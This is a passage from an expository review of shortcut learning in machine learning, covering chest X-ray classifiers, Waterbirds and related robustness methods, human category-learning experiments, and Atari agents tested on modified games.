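When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, at most four had a larger effect. Swapping the markers moved the prediction for the negative image from near certainty to about even odds, but it did not overturn the diagnosis of the positive image, so the network was also using other features, including the patient's position. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds of a positive diagnosis.

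A test at another hospital cannot expose every shortcut of this kind. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so a model could rely on either and still pass. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The loss of half that performance supports this, but they did not measure how much of the rest also came from shortcuts.

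The models probably did little harm, because doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Better data collection can remove some of the cues. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reported that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular dataset built by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But a model can fail even on data from the hospital where it was trained. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 model that had an AUC of 0.76 on its own test set and 0.67 on a second set covering a longer period at the same institution.

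### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Swapping a marker tests one small cue at a time, but image generators now let researchers add a whole disease to a real X-ray and see which of a model's predictions change. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, combined two existing systems into an editor for this purpose. If a user types "right upper lobe mass", for example, the editor adds one and is designed to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged.

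A radiologist and a radiology resident each reviewed 400 edited images without knowing what each edit was meant to add. They judged 93% of the images realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have contained them, and the researchers dropped the other two. The reviewers saw no real X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high.

Cooke and colleagues then used the editor to add diseases to normal X-rays and gave the edited images to four existing diagnostic models. All four also changed their scores for diseases that the researchers had not asked the editor to add. Adding another finding raised ElixrB's score for pneumonia or for fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ seemed the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The models may have learned that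 patients with one visible disease tend to have others.

However, some of these changes may have been correct. When asked for something else, the editor enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images for most findings, and a model that then reports an enlarged heart is correct. The editor could also have left traces that are invisible to people but detectable by networks, as in the experiments with non-robust features. The size of the shortcut effect is therefore uncertain, though an enlarged heart would not easily explain why a model also reports a hernia.

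When the team trained a new model on real and edited images together, its AUC rose by 3% to 19% on data from the two sources used to build the system, and by 1% to 11% for five of the six findings on data from other sources. The new model also had a shortcut, though a milder one. Because each edit added only one disease, the model tended to underrate a finding when another was present.

### Chest drains in MedCLIP

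Treatment can also leave visible signs on an X-ray. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain. A model that learns to detect the drain will identify patients doctors have already diagnosed, and may miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis. In an earlier study, a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains but only 0.770 on those without.

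In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of its image network and trained each to detect pneumothorax. The last probe had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. From the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks onwards, the probes' confidence also differed between images with and without drains. In earlier experiments with artificial cues, small, local marks had affected the later layers, while noise spread over the whole image had affected the earlier ones.

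These results fit a drain shortcut but are weak evidence for one. The difference in AUC is small, and pneumothoraces that need a drain may be easier to see. The drain labels for healthy patients came from another network, which had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. Their attempt to find scanner cues in a second dataset was even less conclusive, because one of its two scanner groups contained only four test images with a pneumothorax.

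### Removing a cue that someone has identified

If researchers know the cue, they can often reduce a model's reliance on it. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several methods for doing this in networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs. They selected training X-rays so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases, then tested the networks on the standard test set and on one where the link was reversed.

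| Training method | AUC, standard test | AUC, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial removal of information about sex | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Separation by distance correlation, with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until they are as common as the others. The two separation methods divide the network's internal representation into a part for the diagnosis and a part for sex, and penalise any statistical dependence between them. On these X-rays, the best of the elaborate methods beat rebalancing by only 0.01, less than the variation between training runs. The advantage was larger on eye scans with an artificial cue. When the link was reversed, rebalancing alone reached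 0.90 and rebalancing combined with distance correlation reached 0.98.

Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *MIMM-X* with two cues at once, sex and age. Reversing both cues reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 82.6% to 42.6%. After the same reversal, accuracy was 70.4% with their own method and 70.3% with rebalancing.

All these methods need a record of the cue for each training image. Rebalancing also needs some images that break the usual link between cue and diagnosis. The early COVID-19 datasets had no such images to repeat, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another.

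### Models that answer without the X-ray

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a vision-language model can sometimes take the shortcut of inferring the answer from the wording of the question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then repeated questions about particular findings with another patient's X-ray. A model that relied fully on the relevant evidence would keep its correct answers when both patients had the finding or both lacked it, and change them all when only one had it.

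| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about equally often whether or not the finding changed. The other three models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when they should have changed. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than both LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On a subset where every finding was present, it scored 91.8% because it nearly always answered "yes".

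These are open-weight models, but the best commercial models of 2025 also answered questions about missing images. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical, and found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and two other models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This is partly because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. But the models also often described the missing images in detail, and most of the medical images Gemini 3 Pro made up showed disease. In an example from *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 and three other models still chose a diagnosis with no image, while the older GPT-4o declined to answer. The successors to the models in both studies may behave differently.

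### How radiologists compare

Lotfinia and colleagues also gave 200 cases, balanced between "yes" and "no" answers, to two radiologists, who scored 86% and 82%. The models scored between 50% and 73%. On another benchmark, Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on the questions and answers alone, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10% on unseen questions. Since it never saw an X-ray, it must have relied on clues in the questions rather than on better diagnosis.

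Networks can flag disease that radiologists miss. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence* (2022) included 38 X-rays from patients with confirmed COVID-19 that the original radiologist had marked as normal. The model flagged 17 of them, while most of the radiologists in the study also missed the signs. Other COVID-19 models easily learned shortcuts, so this count alone does not establish that the network was responding to disease in the lungs. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis, and Zech and colleagues suggest this is one reason recorded disease rates vary between hospitals.

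None of these comparisons tracked radiologists as they moved between hospitals, or measured how often expectation or inattention made them overlook something. Expectation can also be reasonable. Zech and colleagues point out that an X-ray alone cannot establish pneumonia, and that doctors combine it with the patient's history and symptoms. A doctor who knows that a patient comes from a ward full of severe cases has good reason to suspect disease, and a network that recognises the ward's scanner is using much the same information. But the doctor knows where the suspicion came from and can reconsider it in a different hospital, while the network produces a single score that already combines evidence from the scanner and the lungs.

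## Categories with two cues: what networks and people learn

An X-ray contains more cues than anyone can list, so it is hard to say how well the lungs or the hospital marks alone predict the diagnosis. Researchers can control this in artificial datasets with one true cue and one spurious one. The best known is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

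| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%. The average is high despite this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so getting them all wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

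### How the more reliable cue settles every conflict

Training that minimises error favours the more reliable of two noisy cues, as in the star-and-moon problem, and a small calculation shows how completely. Suppose that the bird, as far as the classifier can make it out, points to the right label in 90% of images, and the background does so in 95%. Suppose also that the two classes are equally common and that, for a given label, the two cues err independently. By Bayes' rule, each cue then multiplies the odds by the ratio of how often it is right to how often it is wrong, which is 9 for the bird and 19 for the background. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum:

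log odds of "waterbird" = b ln 9 + g ln 19 ≈ 2.2b + 2.9g

Here b is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and g is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. For what looks like a landbird on water, the sum is −2.2 + 2.9 = 0.7, so the classifier should answer "waterbird", with a probability of 68%. Whenever the two cues conflict, the best possible classifier follows the background. The bird changes only the probability, so this classifier makes the same decisions as one that uses only the background.

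This classifier is right 95% of the time on images like the training set. If the backgrounds become random, its accuracy falls to 50%, whereas a classifier that used only the bird would still get 90%. But using only the bird would raise the error rate in training from 5% to 10%. Which cue the classifier follows also depends on a small difference in reliability. If the bird were right 96% of the time, its weight would be ln 24, or about 3.2, and the classifier would follow the bird instead of the background whenever the two conflicted.

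The calculation assumes that the bird is an unreliable cue. In Waterbirds, however, the species determines the label, so a classifier that recognised every bird would never need the background. Networks must use the background for some other reason.

### A preference for simple cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks rely on whichever cue is simplest. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. One piece is enough if one class always has positive values and the other negative ones, but six are needed if the classes alternate in seven bands.

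In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Four standard network designs reached 100% accuracy. Replacing the vehicles with randomly chosen ones hardly changed the networks' outputs, but replacing the digits in the same way made the outputs unrelated to the label. One of the designs told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there were no digits, so the vehicles were not too difficult to learn.

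Another experiment used lists of numbers instead of pictures. One number, the simple cue, separated the classes with a single cut but was right only 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers was always right but required the seven-band rule. Small networks scored about 95% on new data, and dropped to 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple cue. Without that cue in the data, the same networks reached 100%. Here the networks relied on a less reliable cue because it was easier, whereas in the two-cue calculation the more reliable cue prevailed. Relying on the easier cue reduced their accuracy even on data like the training set.

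Both datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used such data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They supply one and establish simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the spurious cues in real photographs are simple, which is plausible for a cue such as a blue lake, but they did not measure this.

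### Two ways the training data favour the background

Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) designed tasks in which the true features always predict the category and need only a straight boundary, while the background is sometimes misleading. Simple classifiers still used the background, and Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two imbalances in the data, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

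Geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. If gradient descent trains a linear classifier for long enough, it tends towards the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 in the right direction. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights on the true features have to grow as the number of images grows, perhaps because a larger set contains more hard cases. The classifier can then keep its total weight smaller by using the background to classify the majority of images and the true features mainly for the few exceptions.

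Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the exceptions, divided by the size needed to fit all the images without the background. If the background takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When exceptions are rare, r is small. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. An image that scored 1 with its usual background then scores at most 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 with the opposite one, so the classifier gets it wrong. As exceptions become as common as the rest, r approaches 1, and the upper limit on w approaches 0.

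Statistical skew comes from how gradient descent starts. At first every image has about the same influence, so the average push on the background's weight is the share of images where the background matches the label minus the share where it does not. With a 95% match, the push is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, close to the push of 1 on a cue that is always right. Later steps reduce the background's relative influence only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the amount of training, so halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

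Nagarajan and colleagues tested this second effect by copying the majority images until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. This changed the frequencies but not the geometry of the data. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the spurious cue than networks trained on the original, balanced set. This is strong evidence that frequency has an effect of its own, at least on the altered digits and small photographs they used.

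### Training for the worst group

If average loss leads a network to neglect the rare groups, one remedy is to minimise the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[L(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from group g.

This resembles adversarial training, except that the adversary chooses one of four groups instead of a change to the pixels. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight and raise it while that group's loss is high.

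At first the method had mixed results. A large network can memorise its whole training set, including all 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves no group with a high training loss to reduce. On a set of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious cue was gender, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. To get consistent gains, Sagawa and colleagues had to stop the network from memorising by penalising large weights or ending training early.

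| Waterbirds | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

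The same limits made ordinary training much worse for the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every image must get some wrong, and the average loss rises least if those are the exceptions. The 6.7% after a single pass also suggests that the network learns the background first and the exceptions later, as the account of statistical skew predicts.

The best settings add an allowance of C/√n to the loss of a group with n images, because small groups are easier to memorise. This allowance is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. But training the network on all four groups equally often reached 88.0%, so most of the gain comes from rebalancing. As with chest X-rays, both methods need a record of the spurious cue for every training image.

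### The network had also learned the bird

A network that relies on the background to classify bird images might never have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

| Background matched the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
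|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the misleading background was removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well, even the one trained without any exceptions.

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the network failed mainly because of how its last layer weighted its features. They retrained only that layer, from scratch, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly more than worst-group training had achieved, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. So much of the failure on Waterbirds is one of performance rather than competence, as with the vision transformer that needed only a retrained last layer to classify objects by shape.

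The networks, however, had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the relevant features before they saw Waterbirds. To address this, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone, so an imperfect shortcut mostly keeps a network from using what it has learned about the harder cue. When the digit always matched, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy, so a perfect shortcut can keep a network from learning the harder cue well.

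Retraining only the last layer also does not always change behaviour as much as retraining the whole network. For an ordinary ResNet-50, retraining the last layer on photographs repainted in random styles raised shape bias from 21% to 34%, while a network trained entirely on such images reached 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious cues.

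### Training sets without any exceptions

Waterbirds has 240 training images in which the background does not match the type of bird. Real datasets may have none, as with the early COVID-19 collections. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) compared several remedies with and without these mismatched images.

| Method | Worst group, with exceptions | Worst group, without exceptions |
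|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Worst-group training | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| An earlier image-editing method, given exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated background swapping | over 92% | 92.2% |

Worst-group training did less well here than in the original experiments, probably because Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy, without group information, to decide when to stop training. The last column shows the larger contrast. When the data contain no exceptions, last-layer retraining fails because nothing in them indicates which of the network's features to trust, even though a network trained on such data can still recognise the birds.

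Automated background swapping creates exceptions to the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds. A second network learns from 287 hand-labelled images to separate birds from backgrounds, an image generator fills in the gaps the birds leave, and the program pastes the birds onto other backgrounds. The method works because a person has specified that the background does not matter.

Other work suggests that a network's accuracy also depends on which exceptions it sees in training. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small training sets from Waterbirds, keeping the number of images from each group fixed. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% with easy images and 52.2% with difficult ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group between training and testing, and worst-group accuracy fell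 notably for most existing remedies. A network can therefore do well on the 56 waterbirds on land, and on others like them, without having learned to ignore backgrounds in general.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining on far more images has not removed the problem. Roder and Schweighofer also tested large models not trained on Waterbirds. CLIP got 60.0% of all test images right and 31.5% of the worst group. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, got 86.5% and 70.6%, although its instructions were to ignore the background.

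Some of these errors may have other causes. A model that has not seen the training labels has to guess which birds count as waterbirds and which as landbirds in the dataset, and some of the labels are wrong. The tests did not include the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may do better.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, looked at how such models represent a scene. The image encoders of CLIP and of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, turn each picture into a vector. The vector for an object in a scene is close to the sum of a vector for the object and one for the background:

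z ≈ v(object) + v.

For SigLIP 2, the cosine similarity between the two sides was 0.91. The background therefore remains strongly present in the vector, where a classifier can rely on it.

The sum also suggests a way to reduce the background's influence. If a researcher pastes one bird onto many random backgrounds and averages the vectors, the background part approaches the same constant for every bird, so differences between the averages come from the birds. Zaazou and Thomas trained the encoder to produce this average whatever the background, then fitted an ordinary classifier to its output.

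| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, ordinary classifier | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Original encoder, last-layer retraining | 91.3% | not tested | 92.2% | not tested |
| Encoder trained to classify the same pasted images | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Encoder trained on the averages | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

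The last row hardly changes when the exceptions are removed from the classifier's training set. But the encoder had already been trained on such exceptions, in images of birds on random backgrounds made from the same two photograph collections as Waterbirds. This exposure does not explain the whole result, because an encoder trained on the same pasted images in the usual way did worse (third row). Zaazou and Thomas also report gains of more than 10 points on unedited photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. They note that the method works only when the spurious cue is in a separate part of the image, and that it makes the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds.

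Backgrounds are only one kind of spurious cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns from questions about real images and found that the 15 large vision-language models it tested often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns they had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance.

### People and networks taught the same categories

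Waterbirds would not be a fair test for people, since most adults already know what a duck looks like. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) therefore taught people and networks five new categories. Each image showed a figure made of small coloured patches arranged into five bars. Each category had its own shape, defined by how the bars fitted together, and a second distinguishing feature. Depending on the experiment, this was the position and colour of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

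In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training images for one second each, guessed the category and were told whether they were right. Between blocks of training, they classified new images without feedback. Some of these had the shape of one category and the second feature of another, and some had only one of the two features. The networks, mainly a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, learned from 2,000 training images of the same kind.

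When shape and a second feature both always predicted the category, the networks relied mostly on the second feature. People relied on shape in three of the four experiments. When the only cue in an image was the patch, the bar colour or the patch size, they scored 20% to 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. They had learned nothing useful about these features, although every training image had included them.

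Malhotra and colleagues then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, so that shape predicted the category only 80% of the time, while the second feature still predicted it every time. The networks used the second feature almost exclusively. People kept using shape in the same three experiments and still scored at chance on the second feature. Someone who uses only shape, and guesses when it is missing, can expect to get at most 84% of these training images right (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so people were giving up accuracy by ignoring a perfect cue.

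Colour of the whole figure was the exception. When colour was as reliable as shape, 13 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape, and hardly anyone used both. When colour was the better predictor, 18 relied on colour and 7 on shape. The difference between 13 and 18 could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

Competition from shape does not fully explain what people missed. In another experiment, the figures had no consistent shape, and ten people learned each of the remaining features.

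| The only feature that predicted the category | People's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | 98.7% |
| Average size of the patches | 52.4% |
| Colour of one bar | 21.5% |
| Position and colour of one patch | 17.5% |

The network learned all four. People failed on the last two even when the researchers told them which feature to look for, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus. They could see the patches, since participants in a pilot study could point to where a particular patch had been. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is memory. To learn the bar colours, for instance, someone might have to remember five colours and compare them with those of earlier images in the same category.

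The researchers also simulated an ideal statistical learner with no prior preferences, which learned both features at once. People and networks both fell short of it by mostly using one feature, and the networks usually made the better choice on the training data. This complicates the idea that people simply learn better. The human preference helps when the patch is an accident of the training set, but hurts when the patch defines the category.

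### Children's shape bias and people's false associations

The preference for shape starts early. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object with a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. All three groups gave more weight to shape than to size or texture, and the preference grew stronger with age. In young children it was much weaker when the task was to group objects that belonged together, without a name. Landau and colleagues took this as a sign that the preference comes from learning language and not from vision in general.

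People's bias toward shape may itself be a learned association. Many of the first nouns children learn name things with a typical shape, such as cups and balls, so paying attention to shape helps them learn more nouns. Malhotra and colleagues cite longitudinal studies in which researchers produced a shape bias in very young children by intensively teaching them new categories.

Backgrounds also affect how well people recognize objects. In 2004 Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter briefly showed people edited photographs in which an object appeared in a fitting or an unfitting scene, much as in Waterbirds. People named the objects more accurately when the scene fitted, and the scenes more accurately when the object fitted.

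People can even learn associations that are not in the data. In an experiment published in 1976, David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read 26 statements about members of one group and 13 about members of another. Both groups had nine desirable behaviours for every four undesirable ones, but participants attributed too many of the undesirable behaviours to the smaller group and judged it less favourably. By contrast, a network that uses the background in Waterbirds relies on a correlation that is present in its training set.

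### Earlier experience or a different way of learning?

The adults in these experiments had decades of experience in which shape was a good guide to what things are. Malhotra and colleagues tried to give a network comparable experience by starting with a ResNet-50 that had learned to favour shape from photographs repainted in random styles. On the new figures, it used shape more than before but switched to the other feature when that was more predictive, even when the researchers froze every layer except the last. They infer that people's biases constrain later learning in a way that the network's do not.

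Zaazou and Thomas's experiment with pasted birds supports a different conclusion. Their encoder also stayed frozen while a new classifier learned from misleading data, but worst-group accuracy stayed above 90%. The results may differ because of what the earlier training removed. Training on repainted photographs teaches a network to use shape, but the network can still represent the colour of a bar or the position of a patch, and a new last layer can use anything the earlier layers represent. Training on the averages removed much of the background from the representation, so the classifier had little of it to use. Earlier training can therefore protect a network from a spurious cue, but so far only from one that someone chose in advance.

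People probably also differ from networks in how they learn. Networks can learn arbitrary labels for huge numbers of images of random noise, which no person could do, and the same capacity lets them pick up a single telltale patch. Limited memory and attention keep people from learning many such cues, whether spurious or real, but would not stop them from learning an easy one. In these experiments, most people used the colour of the whole figure, the feature most like a Waterbirds background, when it predicted the category better than shape did.

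## Atari agents that fail when the game gets easier

Spurious cues can also mislead a system that learns from reward. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, the agent and the game's built-in program each move a paddle up and down on opposite sides of the screen to hit a ball back and forth. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that trained agents positioned their paddle based largely on where the opponent's paddle was, rather than where the ball was.

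The built-in program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so their heights have a correlation above 0.99. An agent that matches the height of the opponent's paddle will usually be in position to hit the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue. The agent earns the same reward whether it follows the ball or the paddle.

The researchers noticed the problem because they had built an agent whose decisions they could read. It used a decision tree to choose moves from a list of objects and relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects. In the situation they examined, the tree used the distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Saliency maps, like those for the X-ray models, did not reveal the problem in ordinary deep networks, because they marked the ball as well as both paddles, as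 one would expect for a good player. But when the researchers hid the opponent, which kept playing, both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play.

In another test, the opponent stood still after each return until the agent had hit the ball. Suppose the ball leaves the opponent's paddle at height 40 and reaches the agent's side at height 120. In the normal game, the opponent's paddle would follow the ball to about 120. In the test it stays at 40, so an agent that copies its height misses. The ball's movement is unchanged, so a player who watches the ball has the same task as before.

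When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the readable agent's inputs and retrained it, it could play both the normal game and the version with the hidden opponent. This is strong evidence that the original agent had used the opponent as a shortcut. The evidence is less direct for ordinary networks, because a screen with a missing paddle is unfamiliar and might confuse even a network that relied on the ball. The motionless opponent is a better test for them, since every object still looks as it did in training.

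### Ruling out difficulty

An agent's score may fall on a harder version of a game only because the game is harder. Researchers therefore began to test agents on changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, for a person. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for making such changes. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so the tool changes values in a game's memory while the game runs. To stop the Pong opponent, it keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its earlier height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

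A game that is easier for people may be harder for a program to learn. To check, the HackAtari team trained new agents on the changed games. All the agents in the table used PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the changed game | Trained and tested on the changed game |
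|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after each return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: player can use only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or falling coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three games, the new agents did about as well as the old ones had done on the original versions. The old agents must therefore have failed because of what they had learned, not because the changed games were too hard for PPO.

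In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, even the new agents scored nothing. The player in Kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys earns more points, so agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch. Without monkeys, those points are gone, and an agent that starts with random moves may never reach another source of points. The original agent had learned the behaviour that earned more reward, so a score of zero here is not evidence of a spurious cue. When the Pong researchers added a reward for getting closer to the baby, their readable agent completed the level.

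### Fifteen games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested many more agents with an expanded version of HackAtari. Six of the algorithms were ordinary deep-learning methods that take the screen's pixels as input. They included DQN, the first such method to master many Atari games, and IMPALA, which has a larger network and collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second, and could not learn during the test.

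The researchers measured how far an agent's lead over a random player changed. If M is the agent's score and R the random player's score on the same version, then

change = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|.

In Pong, the score is the points won minus the points lost, and a random player gets −20.6 on both versions. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, which cut its lead over the random player by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, which cut its lead by only 10%.

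The main comparison covered 15 games with one change each. The table gives seven of them, with scores before and after the change.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after each return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
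| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| BankHeist: police cars replace two banks | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

IMPALA lost more than half of its lead on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms did worse. Even a change that players might not notice could sharply lower an agent's score. When the shields in Space Invaders moved three pixels to the right, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, though IMPALA's fell only from 11,514 to 8,252.

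The count of ten includes Bowling, even though IMPALA's score there rose from 45 to 62. The formula treats this as a loss because the random player's score rose more, from 63 to 90. Blüml and colleagues also picked these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the count does not measure how often an arbitrary change would cause a failure. Turning all of Breakout's blocks red, for example, did not hurt PPO's performance. On the other hand, nobody used a program to search for the most damaging change, as researchers have done against Go programs.

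Some of the failures look like image classifiers' reliance on surface features. A Boxing agent that stops winning when its own figure turns red, for example, has tied its moves to a colour. Other failures, such as the one in Freeway, do not fit this pattern. In that game the player guides a chicken across a busy road. With the cars at a standstill, holding one key should be almost enough to cross, yet DQN's score fell from 27 to 0. It may have learned to time its steps by the cars' movement, but the experiment does not establish this.

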